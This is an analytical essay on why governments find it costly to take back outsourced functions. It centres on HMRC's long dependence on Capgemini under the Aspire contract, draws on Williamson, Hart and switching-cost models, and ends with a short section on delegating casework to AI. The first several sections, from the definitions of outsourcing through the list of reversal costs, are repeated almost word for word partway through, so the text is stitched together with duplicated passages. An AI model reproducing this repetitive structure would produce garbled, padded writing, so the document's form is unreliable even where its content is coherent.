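# The cost of taking back outsourced government functions, and what it implies for delegation to AI

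## What does it mean to hand over a public function and take it back?

Since the 1980s governments have paid outside organisations, mostly private companies, to run services and computer systems that public employees used to run. Some governments have later tried to take the work back and found it slow and expensive. One well-documented case is the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). It took the first step towards replacing its main IT contract, Aspire, in 2012, according to *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016), a memorandum by the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament. Thirteen years later HMRC was still enlarging a successor contract with the same supplier, the IT company Capgemini. HMRC's public notice *Retained Core Business Services (CBP)* (2025) adds £107 million to that contract, bringing its total to £322 million, on the ground that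 a change of supplier is "not feasible for technical reasons".

HMRC was slow to leave even though, for most of those years, it had a deadline and government policy supported leaving. The word "outsourcing" covers several different transactions, and what HMRC had handed over is part of the reason for the delay.

### Outsourcing, insourcing and the forms between them

Outsourcing means paying an outside organisation to carry out a function that the state remains responsible for. If a contractor fails to empty the bins, residents complain to the council, which still has to get the bins emptied. Selling a state telephone company is not outsourcing, because the state no longer has to provide telephone service. Insourcing means returning an outsourced function to the state's own staff or to a company the state owns.

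Many arrangements fall between a council's own workforce and a private contractor. *Government outsourcing*, a report by Sasse, Nickson and colleagues (2020) for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, ranks them by how much control the public body keeps. The council keeps the most control over a separate business unit inside it, which often has to bid against private firms for its own work. Organisations shared by two or more public bodies come next, such as the call centre that a district and a county council in Cambridgeshire set up in 2005. A trading company belongs wholly to its council but can sell to other customers. It employs its own staff and need not offer them the full local government pension. In a joint venture, the council shares risks and profits with a partner. In Staffordshire's joint venture for roads, the council set the direction, the contractor Amey supplied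 engineering expertise, and both provided staff.

Writers disagree about what counts as insourcing. Sasse and colleagues include jointly owned organisations. The British government's guidance note *Insourcing and the Public Interest Test* (2026) requires "direct operation and control", often with staff on the public body's own payroll, although it accepts that a wholly owned company can meet this requirement. The stricter definition is better for thinking about costs, because a joint venture leaves some of the expertise with a private partner. Classification can also depend on who provided the service before. When Sasse and colleagues counted changes in waste collection, they recorded a council's move to a trading company as insourcing if the service had been run by a private contractor, and as outsourcing if it had been run by the council's own business unit.

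### Why governments outsourced, and how much

In Britain the practice began with local services such as waste collection and spread to prisons, hospitals and large IT projects. Conservative and Labour governments from Thatcher to Cameron extended it on much the same reasoning, that competition and private expertise would cut costs and raise quality. Early on it often worked. Sasse and colleagues report that public bodies made large savings, sometimes up to 20% of operating costs, when they first contracted out waste collection, cleaning, catering and maintenance. Across all services, though, they found that many of the savings came from worse pay and conditions for staff. Outsourcing probation, benefits assessments and asylum accommodation went badly. Sasse and colleagues trace failed contracts to weak competition, performance that nobody could measure properly, risk passed to the wrong party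 and poor contract management.

The cost advantage has since faded because public bodies became more efficient in response to competition, for which outsourcing deserves some credit. In many services, contractors and in-house teams now differ little in cost, so a government that brings such a service back today should not expect to save 20%.

When Sasse and colleagues wrote, British public bodies were spending £292 billion a year on procurement, more than a third of all public spending and up from £112 billion in 1987 (both figures at 2019 prices). The Government Commercial Function (2026), a network of about 6,000 civil servants in commercial roles, now puts the total at more than £400 billion, although inflation accounts for some of the rise. These sums include goods and building works as well as services, and outsourcing can't be isolated in the official data, so the totals are best read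 as an upper limit on outsourcing spending. In the United States, the federal government spends twice as much on contractors as on employees, according to *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who have worked with state agencies.

British policy has recently shifted towards taking services back in-house. From April 2027, *PPN 024* (2026), a procurement policy note, requires central government bodies to consider in-house delivery before they buy most services worth more than £1 million. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Measures to rewire the state* (2026) announced a central Insourcing Unit. The Cabinet Office's own cleaners and security guards are among the first candidates for insourcing, once their contracts end in 2028. Cleaning is among the easier services to take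 back, but the government may lack the staff for harder ones. In June 2026, the same month as the policy note, the Cabinet Office director general Jerome Glass defended a decision to outsource the running of Synergy, a shared back-office service for several departments. He argued that outsourcing offered the best value for money and that full insourcing would have required more than 1,600 extra staff, according to Civil Service World's *Shared services* (2026).

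### Four things a government can hand over

A contract for "IT services" can move four things out of government: the operation of a system, the ownership of its code and data, the expert work, and decision-making. A government can lose or keep each one separately, and some are harder to recover than others.

The most visible is operation, which means keeping a system or service running from day to day. Under Aspire, Capgemini and its subcontractors ran most of HMRC's major tax systems, along with its data centres, desktop computers and telephones. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) found few significant failures in ten years.

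Owning a program is separate from running it, since a government can own a program that a supplier runs, or run one whose code a supplier owns. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a US state agency that hired a marketing contractor to advertise social services online. The contractor controlled the data. Agency staff could look at a dashboard, but they had to request a spreadsheet and wait for it to get any other figure.

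An outsourced function also involves expert work, such as designing the system, judging what it should do next, and knowing whether a supplier's price for a change is reasonable. A government has retained expertise if its own staff know enough to specify, check and, if necessary, do the outsourced work. HMRC had let too much of this expertise go. The National Audit Office judged that between 2004 and 2012 HMRC depended so heavily on its suppliers' technical capability that it could not manage the contract properly as a commercial deal. HMRC then took back responsibility for the overall design of its systems while the suppliers went on running them, which is good evidence that a government can hold the expertise while suppliers handle the operation.

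The decision itself, such as who qualifies for a benefit or who owes more tax, comes last. Sasse and colleagues treat the most important decisions, such as policy on tax and spending or the use of force to keep order, as inherently governmental, and few governments would knowingly hand them over. But governments can unknowingly hand over smaller decisions that are built into a supplier's software. In 2023 US states had to start renewing people's enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and asked their suppliers to improve the systems that did it. In 29 states and the District of Columbia, the code tested eligibility by household, although the rules require a test for each person and no official had chosen to do otherwise. About 500,000 people, mostly children, wrongly lost their cover for a time. The Communications of the ACM article attributes the late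 discovery of such errors partly to agencies having nobody who could read the code or even query the agency's own data.

A contract may formally cover only the operation of a system, but the government tends to lose its expertise too, because people learn a system by running it. Without that expertise, the government is poorly placed to notice what has happened to the rest of the function.

### Degrees of reversal

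Taking a function back is also a matter of degree, and the break-up of Aspire contains most of the steps.

The smallest is to change supplier, as HMRC's predecessor, the Inland Revenue, did in 2004 when it replaced an earlier IT supplier with Capgemini. This is not strictly insourcing, since the work stays outside government. But many of the costs are the same, because a new operator has to learn the system whether it is a company or a government department. When those costs are so high that the buyer stays with a worse or more expensive arrangement, the situation is called lock-in, and it strengthens the bargaining position of the incumbent, the supplier that holds the contract.

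A government can go further and take over the management while the supplier's staff keep doing the work. In January 2015 HMRC took over Capgemini's contracts, together worth around £250 million a year, with the two main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture. It did so partly to learn more about what the two firms provided, so that it could later put those services out to competition.

Employing the people is a bigger step. In December 2015, 228 supplier staff and contractors moved to a new government-owned company to help HMRC run three of the former Aspire services. British employment law makes such transfers easier because people who spend more than half their working time on a service keep their existing terms when it changes hands. The rule exists to protect workers, but it also gives the government a chance to take on people who already know the job, though they can still leave.

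Sometimes there is no team to transfer, or the supplier keeps the software and the data, so the government has to rebuild the function from nothing. The state agency with the advertising contractor tried this on a small scale when it set out to build its own pipeline for campaign data. The work is routine for a data engineer, but the agency didn't have one. Records disappeared when staff merged tables, and some figures came out wrong by a factor of 1,000. The agency saw that it lacked the skill and considered buying a commercial product, mainly because an engineer would come with it.

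A single contract can end in several of these ways at once. Under the plan the National Audit Office described in 2016, HMRC would bring eight IT services from Capgemini and Fujitsu in-house, buy replacements for another five, and leave five more with the old suppliers until 2020.

### What reversal costs

Reversal cost is everything a government pays or loses in taking a function back. It has five main components:

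- Exit payments, such as fees for ending a contract early or the price of equipment, software and intellectual property that belong to the supplier.
- Rebuilding. The government has to recruit managers and specialists, buy infrastructure and licences, recover its data and relearn what the supplier's staff knew. In 2016 HMRC put the gap in its IT workforce's skills at 25%.
- Double running, the period in which the government pays for the old service and the new one together so that the second can safely take over from the first.
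- Lost service, meaning the delays, errors and breakdowns that the change itself causes. HMRC's systems bring in some £500 billion of tax a year, so even a small failure there could cost more than the whole IT budget.
- Concessions to the supplier. Capgemini, for instance, pressed for extensions on some services as a condition of releasing others early.

The first three are fairly easy to budget for. Officials know, or can find out, the contract's terms for early exit and how many people they need to hire. Lost service and concessions are harder because nobody knows their size until something has failed or the negotiation is over, so I expect business cases to understate them.

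## What does it mean to hand over a public function and take it back?

Since the 1980s governments have paid outside organisations, most of them private companies, to run services and computer systems that public employees used to run. Some governments have later tried to take the work back and found it slow and expensive. For example, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), took the first step towards replacing its main IT contract, Aspire, in 2012, according to *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016), a memorandum from the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament. In 2025 HMRC was still enlarging a successor contract with the same supplier, the IT company Capgemini. It added £107 million, for a new total of £322 million, because a change of supplier was "not feasible for technical reasons", according to its public notice, *Retained Core Business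 Services (CBP)* (2025).

For most of those years HMRC had a deadline and the support of government policy, but leaving was still slow. This was partly because of what HMRC had handed over, which can vary because "outsourcing" covers several different transactions.

### Outsourcing, insourcing and the forms between them

Outsourcing means paying an outside organisation to carry out a function for which the state remains responsible. If a contractor fails to empty the bins, residents complain to the council, and the council still has to find someone to empty them. Selling a state telephone company is not outsourcing, because the state no longer has to provide a telephone service. Insourcing means moving an outsourced function back to the state's own staff or to a company the state owns.

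Many arrangements fall between a council's own workforce and a private contractor. *Government outsourcing* (Sasse, Nickson and colleagues, 2020), a report for the London think tank the Institute for Government, ranks them by how much control the public body keeps. The council keeps the most control over a separate business unit inside it, which often has to bid against private firms for its own work. Organisations shared by two or more public bodies come next, such as the call centre that a district and a county council in Cambridgeshire set up in 2005. A council wholly owns its trading company, but the company employs its own staff, can sell to other customers and need not offer the full local government pension. In a joint venture, the council shares risks and profits with a partner. In Staffordshire's joint venture for roads, the council set the direction, the contractor Amey supplied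 engineering expertise, and both provided staff.

Definitions of insourcing differ. Sasse and colleagues include jointly owned organisations. The British government's guidance note *Insourcing and the Public Interest Test* (2026) is stricter. It requires "direct operation and control", often with staff on the public body's own payroll, although a wholly owned company can also qualify. The stricter definition is better for thinking about costs, because the private partner in a joint venture keeps some of the expertise. Classification can also depend on who ran the service before. When Sasse and colleagues counted changes in waste collection, they recorded a council's move to a trading company as insourcing if a private contractor had previously done the work, and as outsourcing if the council's own business unit had.

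### Why governments outsourced, and how much

In Britain, outsourcing began with local services such as waste collection and spread to prisons, hospitals and large IT projects. Conservative and Labour governments from Thatcher to Cameron extended it on much the same reasoning, that competition and private expertise would cut costs and raise quality. Sasse and colleagues report that public bodies made large savings, sometimes up to 20% of operating costs, when they first contracted out waste collection, cleaning, catering and maintenance. Across all services, however, they found that many of the savings came from worse pay and conditions for staff. But outsourcing went badly in probation, benefits assessments and asylum accommodation. They trace failed contracts to weak competition, performance that nobody could measure properly, risk passed to the wrong party and poor contract management.

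The cost advantage has since faded, partly because public bodies became more efficient in response to competition from contractors. In many services, a contractor and an in-house team now cost about the same, so switching in either direction is unlikely to save anything close to 20%.

When Sasse and colleagues wrote, British public bodies were spending £292 billion a year on procurement, more than a third of all public spending. The figure for 1987 was £112 billion at 2019 prices. The Government Commercial Function (2026), the network of about 6,000 civil servants in commercial roles, now puts the total at more than £400 billion, although inflation accounts for some of the rise. These totals include goods and building works as well as services, and the official data do not separate out outsourcing, so they give only an upper limit on spending on outsourcing. In the United States, the federal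 government spends twice as much on contractors as on employees, according to *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who have worked with state agencies.

British policy has recently shifted toward bringing services back in-house. *PPN 024* (2026), a procurement policy note, requires central government bodies, from April 2027, to consider in-house delivery before they buy most services worth more than £1 million. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Measures to rewire the state* (2026) announced a central Insourcing Unit, with the department's own cleaners and security guards among the first candidates once their contracts end in 2028. Cleaning is among the easier functions to take back. For harder ones, the government may lack the staff. In June 2026, the same month as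 the policy note, the Cabinet Office director general Jerome Glass defended a decision to outsource the running of Synergy, a joint back office for several departments. He argued that outsourcing offered the best value for money and that full insourcing would have required more than 1,600 extra staff, according to Civil Service World's *Shared services* (2026).

### Four things a government can hand over

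A contract for "IT services" can move four things out of government: the operation of a system, the ownership of its code and data, the expert work, and decision-making. A government can lose or keep each one separately, and some are harder to recover than others.

Operation, the most visible of these, means keeping a system or service running from day to day. Under Aspire, Capgemini and its subcontractors ran most of HMRC's major tax systems, along with its data centres, desktop computers and telephones. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) found few significant failures in ten years.

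Owning a program is separate from running it, since a supplier can run a program that the government owns, or own the code of a program that the government runs. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a US state agency that had hired a marketing contractor to advertise social services online. The contractor controlled the data. Agency staff could view a dashboard, but they had to request any other figures and wait for a spreadsheet.

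A government can also hand over the expert work of designing the system, judging what it should do next, and knowing whether a supplier's price for a change is reasonable. Retained expertise is the knowledge a government keeps in its own staff so that it can specify, check and if necessary do the outsourced work. HMRC had kept too little of it, and the National Audit Office judged that its heavy dependence on its suppliers' technical capability between 2004 and 2012 limited its ability to manage the contract commercially. HMRC then took back responsibility for the overall design of its systems while the suppliers went on running them, which is good evidence that expertise and operation can be separated.

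The fourth thing a government can hand over is the decision itself, such as who qualifies for a benefit or who owes more tax. Sasse and colleagues treat the most important decisions, such as policy on tax and spending or the use of force to keep order, as inherently governmental, and few governments would knowingly sign them away. But governments can unknowingly hand over smaller decisions to the suppliers who write their software. In 2023 US states had to start renewing people's enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and asked their suppliers to improve the systems that did it. In 29 states and the District of Columbia, the code turned out to test eligibility by household, which no official had chosen, although the rules require a test for each person. About 500,000 people, mostly children, wrongly lost their cover for a time. The Communications of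 the ACM article attributes the late discovery of such errors partly to agencies having nobody who could read the code or even query the agency's own data.

A contract may formally cover only the operation of a system, but expertise tends to move to the contractor too, because people learn a system by running it. Once the government has lost that expertise, it is poorly placed to notice what has happened to the rest of the function.

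### Degrees of reversal

Taking a function back is also a matter of degree, and the history of Aspire contains most of the steps.

The smallest step is to change supplier. The Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, did this in 2004 when it replaced its IT supplier with Capgemini. Many of the costs are the same as for insourcing, even though the work stays outside government, because a new operator has to learn the system whether it is a company or a government department. Lock-in occurs when those costs are so high that the buyer stays with a worse or more expensive arrangement. It gives the incumbent, the current supplier, more bargaining power.

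A government can go further and take over the management while the supplier's staff keep doing the work. In January 2015 HMRC took over Capgemini's contracts with its two main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture, which were together worth around £250 million a year. It did so partly to learn more about what the two firms provided, so that it could later put those services out to competition.

Employing the people is a bigger step. In December 2015, 228 supplier staff and contractors moved to a new government-owned company to help HMRC run three of the former Aspire services. British employment law makes such transfers easier because people who spend more than half their working time on a service keep their existing terms when it changes hands. The rule exists to protect workers, but it also gives the government a chance to take on people who already know the job, though they can still leave.

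Sometimes the government has to rebuild the function from nothing, because there is no team to transfer or the supplier keeps the software and the data. The state agency with the advertising contractor tried this on a small scale when it set out to build its own flow of data from the campaigns. This is a routine job for a data engineer, but the agency didn't have one. Staff lost records when they merged tables, and some figures were off by a factor of 1,000. The agency saw that it lacked the skill and considered buying a commercial product, mainly for the engineer who would come with it.

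A single contract can end in several of these ways at once. Under the plan the National Audit Office described in 2016, HMRC would bring eight services from Capgemini and Fujitsu in-house, buy replacements for another five, and leave five more with the old suppliers until 2020.

### What reversal costs

Reversal cost is everything a government pays or loses in taking a function back. It has five main components:

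- Exit payments, such as fees for ending a contract early or the price of equipment, software and intellectual property that belong to the supplier.
- Rebuilding. The government has to recruit managers and specialists, buy infrastructure and licences, recover its data and relearn what the supplier's staff knew. In 2016 HMRC put the gap in its IT workforce's skills at 25%.
- Double running, the period in which the government pays for the old service and the new one together so that the second can safely take over from the first.
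- Lost service, meaning the delays, errors and breakdowns that the change itself causes. HMRC's systems bring in some £500 billion of tax a year, so a shortfall of 0.2% would cost more than a year of Aspire.
- Concessions to the supplier. Capgemini, for instance, pressed for extensions on some services as a condition of releasing others early.

Officials can roughly estimate the cost of exit fees, recruitment and dual running before they start. Lost service and concessions are harder to estimate because nobody knows their size until something has failed or the negotiation is over, so business cases probably understate them. The new British test will not help much with this. *Insourcing and the Public Interest Test* mentions exit fees, intellectual property and dual running, and it tells departments to find out early who owns the software licences and data. But the test should take at most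 two days in all but the most complex cases, and officials are to avoid "undue emphasis on risks or barriers to insourcing". That is defensible for a first look, since a fuller assessment follows and can overturn the result, but it leaves the real costing until later, when a department may already have a preferred answer. A government also has to weigh these costs against the cost of staying outsourced, which may well be higher.

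### Handing work to AI

Governments have also begun to hand work to AI systems, sometimes through the same kind of long contract. In October 2026 HMRC awarded the software company Salesforce a 15-year deal worth up to £2 billion that includes AI tools for caseworkers (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). That is two years longer than Aspire, which was to last 13 years with its extension.

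Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that officials or contractors handled before. It can involve any of the four things a government hands to a contractor. Someone has to run the model, and someone owns it and the data it works on, while the expert work and the decision may stay with the caseworker or gradually move to the software. If HMRC wanted some of that casework back in 2035, it would need people who could still do it, and it would have to keep collecting tax while they took over. An AI tool has no staff to transfer, and HMRC could perhaps switch it off in an afternoon. It is an open question whether that would make the work cheaper or more expensive to take back than it was from Capgemini.

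## Why does taking a function back cost more than handing it over?

When a government outsources a function, several companies usually bid for the work. Its own staff still know how to do it, so the government can turn down poor offers and carry on as before. Ten years later, one company knows the work, and most of the officials who once did it have retired, changed jobs or joined the supplier. To take the function back, the government has to pay for knowledge, equipment and a bargaining position that it gave up at the start. Economists and political scientists have studied each of these losses, often in private companies, and their findings help show how much a supplier can charge before it is worth the government's while to leave.

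### From many bidders to one incumbent

Oliver Williamson's Nobel prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), traced the loss of bargaining position to assets that are specific to one relationship. An asset is specific if it would lose much of its value with another customer or in another use. Any council can use a refuse lorry, but a program that calculates one country's tax credits is of little use to anyone else. Some assets are specific from the start. Others become specific through experience, such as a support team that has learned which overnight jobs fail at the end of the tax year, and why. A rival bidder has neither the program nor the team, so a contract that attracted many bidders at the start becomes a bargain between two parties, and remains one at renewal.

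Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". In *Oliver Williamson*, a profile by the Swiss bank UBS, the economist Oliver Hart illustrates it with a coal mine. Any of a country's power companies could build a plant next to the mine, so at first they compete. Once one of them has built there, the others no longer compete, and the plant depends on the mine because it would have to ship in any other coal.

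Dependence does little harm while everything goes to plan. Williamson thought that most people keep their promises most of the time, without working out whether doing so benefits them. He expected trouble when an event the contract does not cover puts a lot of money at stake, because each side may then gain by holding out for better terms. Companies face such events occasionally, but governments cause them every year by passing budgets and changing benefit rules. The supplier depends on the government too, since its specific assets would be worth little if it lost the contract. But a tax authority cannot stop collecting tax while it negotiates, which weakens its bargaining position in a long dispute.

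By 2006 the theory had been tested more than 800 times, according to a count Williamson cited, and the results broadly supported it, though he thought people who design public bodies used it too little. For work that changes often and needs assets with little use elsewhere, he expected buyers to do better with long contracts that contain strong safeguards or, failing that, by owning the operation themselves.

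### What the contract leaves out

A longer contract cannot completely solve the problem, because nobody can write down everything the government will want. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models two kinds of effort that the contract does not cover. Whoever runs the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. They can also put effort *i* into new ideas, which raises quality by *β(i)*, net of the cost of the improvement.

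The public would want the provider to cut costs until one more pound's worth of effort saved one pound net of the damage to quality, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. The damage falls on the government, so a private contractor ignores it and cuts too much, stopping only when *c′(e) = 1*. A public employee needs permission from the government, which takes the damage into account. But employees keep only a small part of the gain from their ideas, so they have less reason to look for savings or improvements. In the model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower.

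Hart and colleagues tested the idea against evidence from American prisons. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. This is weak evidence, since the prisons may have recorded injuries differently and the state's evaluators rated all three highly. A New Jersey detention centre, which the company Esmor ran for the federal immigration service, is a clearer case. The contract specified what types of worker Esmor should employ, but the company could still hire guards who had previously guarded warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

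The same reasoning applies to whether anyone else could take over the work, which matters most for reversal. A contract can require documentation, but it is hard to specify documentation that a stranger could use. A supplier that skimps on it saves money now, and the government pays years later when it tries to leave. This can happen without the supplier intending it, if the supplier puts its best people on the tasks that the government measures.

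Because the contract has gaps, the government also has to pay the contractor when it changes its mind about policy. Suppose a new policy would be worth £10 million more than it costs to carry out. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split such a gain equally, so the government pays the contractor's costs plus £5 million. A public employee would get much less, because the government can give the job to somebody else. If it could get 80% of the gain that way, only the remaining £2 million is left to bargain over, and the employee gets £1 million. Hart and colleagues give the extreme example of a privatised State Department. If Russia renounced communism, the government would have to persuade its foreign-policy contractor to treat Russia differently, and pay it to do so. Ending a service early also changes the contract, so when HMRC wanted to do this, Capgemini asked for extensions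 in return.

### How organisations forget

As the supplier learns the work, the government loses the ability to do it. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and have never written down, so the supplier cannot hand it back in documents. Economists have measured how fast organisations lose experience, mostly by counting the hours workers needed to build aircraft and ships.

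Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's records for the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. When production later slumped, the hours per plane rose, and they kept rising even as output recovered. The figures fit a model in which Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, leaving only 61% after a year. Benkard attributes the loss partly to turnover, which union seniority rules made worse because filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs that were new to them. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane, only about 70% of what its workers had learned applied to it. An outsourced function also changes over the years, so even former staff who came back would find some of their knowledge out of date.

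Benkard's rate of forgetting is probably too high for most organisations. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records of American wartime shipyards and found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a challenge to the Lockheed result by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had been economists at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. Once they allowed for strikes and parts shortages, forgetting explained much less of the rise in costs, although they had no direct data on shortages at Lockheed. They also found that costs at the two companies rose slightly around strikes, when managers replaced workers on the production line, and soon returned to normal.

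The disagreement matters less for a government on a long contract. Lockheed kept building planes throughout this period, whereas a government that outsources a function stops doing it altogether. After ten years, it would have less than 1% of its experience left at Benkard's rate, and about a third left if it lost only 10% a year. Evidence from the strikes suggests a small group of managers can preserve a good deal of that experience, provided they can do the work themselves. Contract managers who only read the supplier's performance reports would be much less useful.

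### When the supplier knows more than the government

Officials who no longer know the work also find it harder to supervise. In principal–agent theory, the standard account of delegation in economics and political science, this is mainly a problem of information. The supplier (the agent) knows more than the government (the principal) and can use that advantage to do less or charge more. The usual remedies are audits, targets and penalties.

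Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, in *Competence versus control* (2020), argue that delegation also creates a more basic problem of power. A competent agent is hard to control because of the benefits it can provide and the trouble it can cause. Even if HMRC's auditors had seen and understood every Capgemini invoice, HMRC would still have needed Capgemini to run the tax systems the next day. A government can keep its agent weaker, for example by approving every step, but then it gets less of the skill it hired the agent for. As the gap in competence between them widens, the threat of dismissal, which should be the government's strongest, becomes less credible. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal–agent theory to AI and count the loss of reversibility among its main risks.

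A government can also fail to control a supplier that it could easily replace. At the New Jersey detention centre, the immigration service had officials on the premises, and one officer complained about the centre's performance months before the riot. Esmor told its guards not to share information with the officials and encouraged the service to reassign the officer. The service did not use all its means of enforcing the contract, which Hart and colleagues attribute to weak incentives inside the agency.

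### How much an incumbent can charge

An incumbent can raise its price and still keep the work, up to the point where the government would do better by leaving. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) analyzes this for US federal agencies replacing mainframe computers. If an agency counts the cost of switching when it compares bids, the incumbent can win at a price equal to its rival's cost plus the switching cost.

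Their model covers a single purchase. For a service that the government pays for every year, and could run itself, the one-off cost has to be spread over the years that remain:

*highest annual price = in-house running cost + reversal cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *n* is the number of years the government will still need the service, and *r* is the discount rate, which accounts for money paid later costing less in today's terms. The fraction converts a lump sum into equal annual payments, as a bank does with a mortgage.

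Suppose that a government could run a service itself for £80 million a year, that taking it back would cost £100 million, and that it will need the service for another ten years. Spread over those ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%, the £100 million is equivalent to about £12 million a year, so the supplier can charge up to about £92 million a year before the government would save money by leaving. If the supplier charges £91 million, it is 14% more expensive than the in-house service would be, but the government would still lose money by leaving.

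Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place at a net gain, after counting the cost of the change. He would therefore presume that staying was efficient in this case. His rule is sensible for deciding what to do now, but the government may still have been wrong to let the reversal cost reach £100 million.

As the government's expertise fades, both parts of the ceiling rise. The government has to spend more on recruitment, training and double running, which adds to the reversal cost, and its annual running cost is higher because a new team will be slower for some years than people who have done the work before. Higher running costs have the larger effect. An extra £1 million on the annual running cost raises the ceiling by £1 million a year, while an extra £1 million on the reversal cost raises it by £120,000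 a year. The table continues the example above with invented figures.

| Situation | In-house cost per year | Reversal cost | Years left | Price ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff still know the work | £80m | £100m | 10 | £92m |
| They have left, so the government must recruit and train | £80m | £150m | 10 | £98m |
| The new team also costs 10% more to run the service | £88m | £150m | 10 | £106m |
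| The same, with a replacement system due in five years | £88m | £150m | 5 | £121m |

The last row helps explain why governments so often leave ageing systems with their suppliers. A government that expects to scrap a system in five years has little time to recover the cost of taking it over. If the replacement runs late, the same calculation can favour staying with the supplier again, and the government pays a high price each time.

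Officials negotiate according to what they think the ceiling is, and they may be wrong. In the 1970s the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large federal computer purchases, could not easily tell whether agencies were exaggerating their conversion costs to avoid supervision or get a bigger budget. A government without its own experts has the same difficulty when a supplier warns that leaving would be slow and dangerous, because it has nobody who can check whether the warning is true.

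### What holds incumbents back

The formula gives the most an incumbent could charge, and many will charge less. One reason is that companies can foresee the later profits and compete for them when they bid for the first contract. Suppose the bidders for a first ten-year contract all expect to earn the extra £12 million a year throughout a second one. Those profits are worth about £71 million when the first contract begins, so a bidder could cut its opening price by up to £8.5 million a year to win. The lower opening price would compensate the government in advance for the higher price later.

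Hart and colleagues consider this possibility for their imaginary foreign-policy contractor and doubt that any company could afford to pay up front for decades of concessions. There are more ordinary obstacles too. Companies usually discount future profits by more than 3.5% a year, so they offer less at the start. Ministers can spend the early savings long before they face the later prices, and the reversal cost may exceed what anyone expected when companies bid.

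Depending on a supplier can also be worth the cost. If a specialist charges £65 million a year for work that would cost £80 million in-house, the savings over ten years have a present value of about £125 million. Paying £100 million to take the function back after ten years has a present value of about £71 million, so the government still saves money overall. This requires a supplier that is better at the job and passes on enough of the saving. Hart and colleagues think private firms usually are better at refuse collection, where cutting costs does little harm to quality. They reach the same view on weapons, because governments can specify how a weapon must perform and private designers have stronger reasons to innovate. In both cases, the buyer can judge whether it got what it paid for much more easily than it could with policy advice or the upkeep of a tax system.

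A buyer can limit its dependence by choosing a more standard product, which more suppliers can run, though Williamson warned that it may perform less well. It can also change how it counts switching costs when it compares bids. Many people involved in federal computer buying believed that the GSA largely ignored these costs in the 1970s, which annoyed agencies that had to change systems for what they saw as no good reason. Around 1980 the GSA gave way and began adding estimated switching costs to the bids of incompatible rivals. Cabral and Greenstein show that the old practice may have had some merit. If the government ignores switching costs, the incumbent has to match its rivals' prices, and if most agencies already use the cheapest supplier, few will have to switch. In one of their examples, with half the agencies tied to each of two suppliers, the government did best by counting only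 about a fifth of the switching costs.

The result depends on the buyer being willing to switch even when switching would leave it worse off. The GSA could make that threat believable because it chose the winner and the agency bore the consequences. Few governments could believably make the same threat about the system that pays pensions.

Concern for its reputation also gives a supplier reason to treat a department fairly, at least if it hopes for work from other departments that will hear how it behaved and could choose someone else. A department may therefore renew a contract because it is satisfied, so renewal does not prove lock-in. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, studied which mainframe suppliers federal agencies chose between 1972 and 1983. Incumbents tended to win again, but he points out that this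 would happen whether customers were satisfied or trapped.

IBM was the exception. About 90% of its private-industry customers stayed with it, while federal agencies left much more often. Greenstein found that much of this difference arose because many agencies owned very old IBM machines, though many observers blamed a hostile congressional committee. IBM sold few compatible replacements for those machines, so the agencies had to convert their programs whether they stayed or left. Agencies whose programs would run on IBM's newer machines chose IBM again about as often as other suppliers' customers stayed with theirs. IBM's advantage came largely from letting customers keep their programs, so it was weakest when they had to rewrite them anyway. A government that has to rebuild a system anyway is therefore in an unusually good position to change who runs it.

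## What did it take the British tax authority to leave its main IT supplier?

The Inland Revenue's change of main IT supplier in 2004 went well. The American company EDS had run its systems until then. In 2003 the department held a competition for the next contract, and Capgemini beat a joint bid from EDS and Accenture. The initial term was ten years, with options to extend it to up to 18, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. The National Audit Office found that the switch had cut the department's expected IT costs by £1.6 billion compared with staying on the old contract, and that service in the first year was acceptable.

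The second exit was much harder than the first. In 2004 one large contractor took over from another, so the department did not have to do the work itself. From 2012 HMRC wanted to break up the contract, run some of the services itself and manage several suppliers for the rest. By then it had also signed away some of the rights that would have helped it leave.

### How the contract grew

HMRC evaluated Capgemini's bid at a total cost of £4.1 billion. In 2014 the National Audit Office estimated that HMRC would have spent £10.4 billion by the time the contract ended in June 2017 (both figures at 2013–14 prices). Most of the difference was extra work. HMRC spent £1.0 billion on bringing in the systems of Customs and Excise, which had merged with the Inland Revenue in 2005, and £3.0 billion on additional services and more ambitious projects. The other £2.3 billion paid for a three-year extension.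 Without the extension, the total would have been £8.1 billion, nearly double the original figure.

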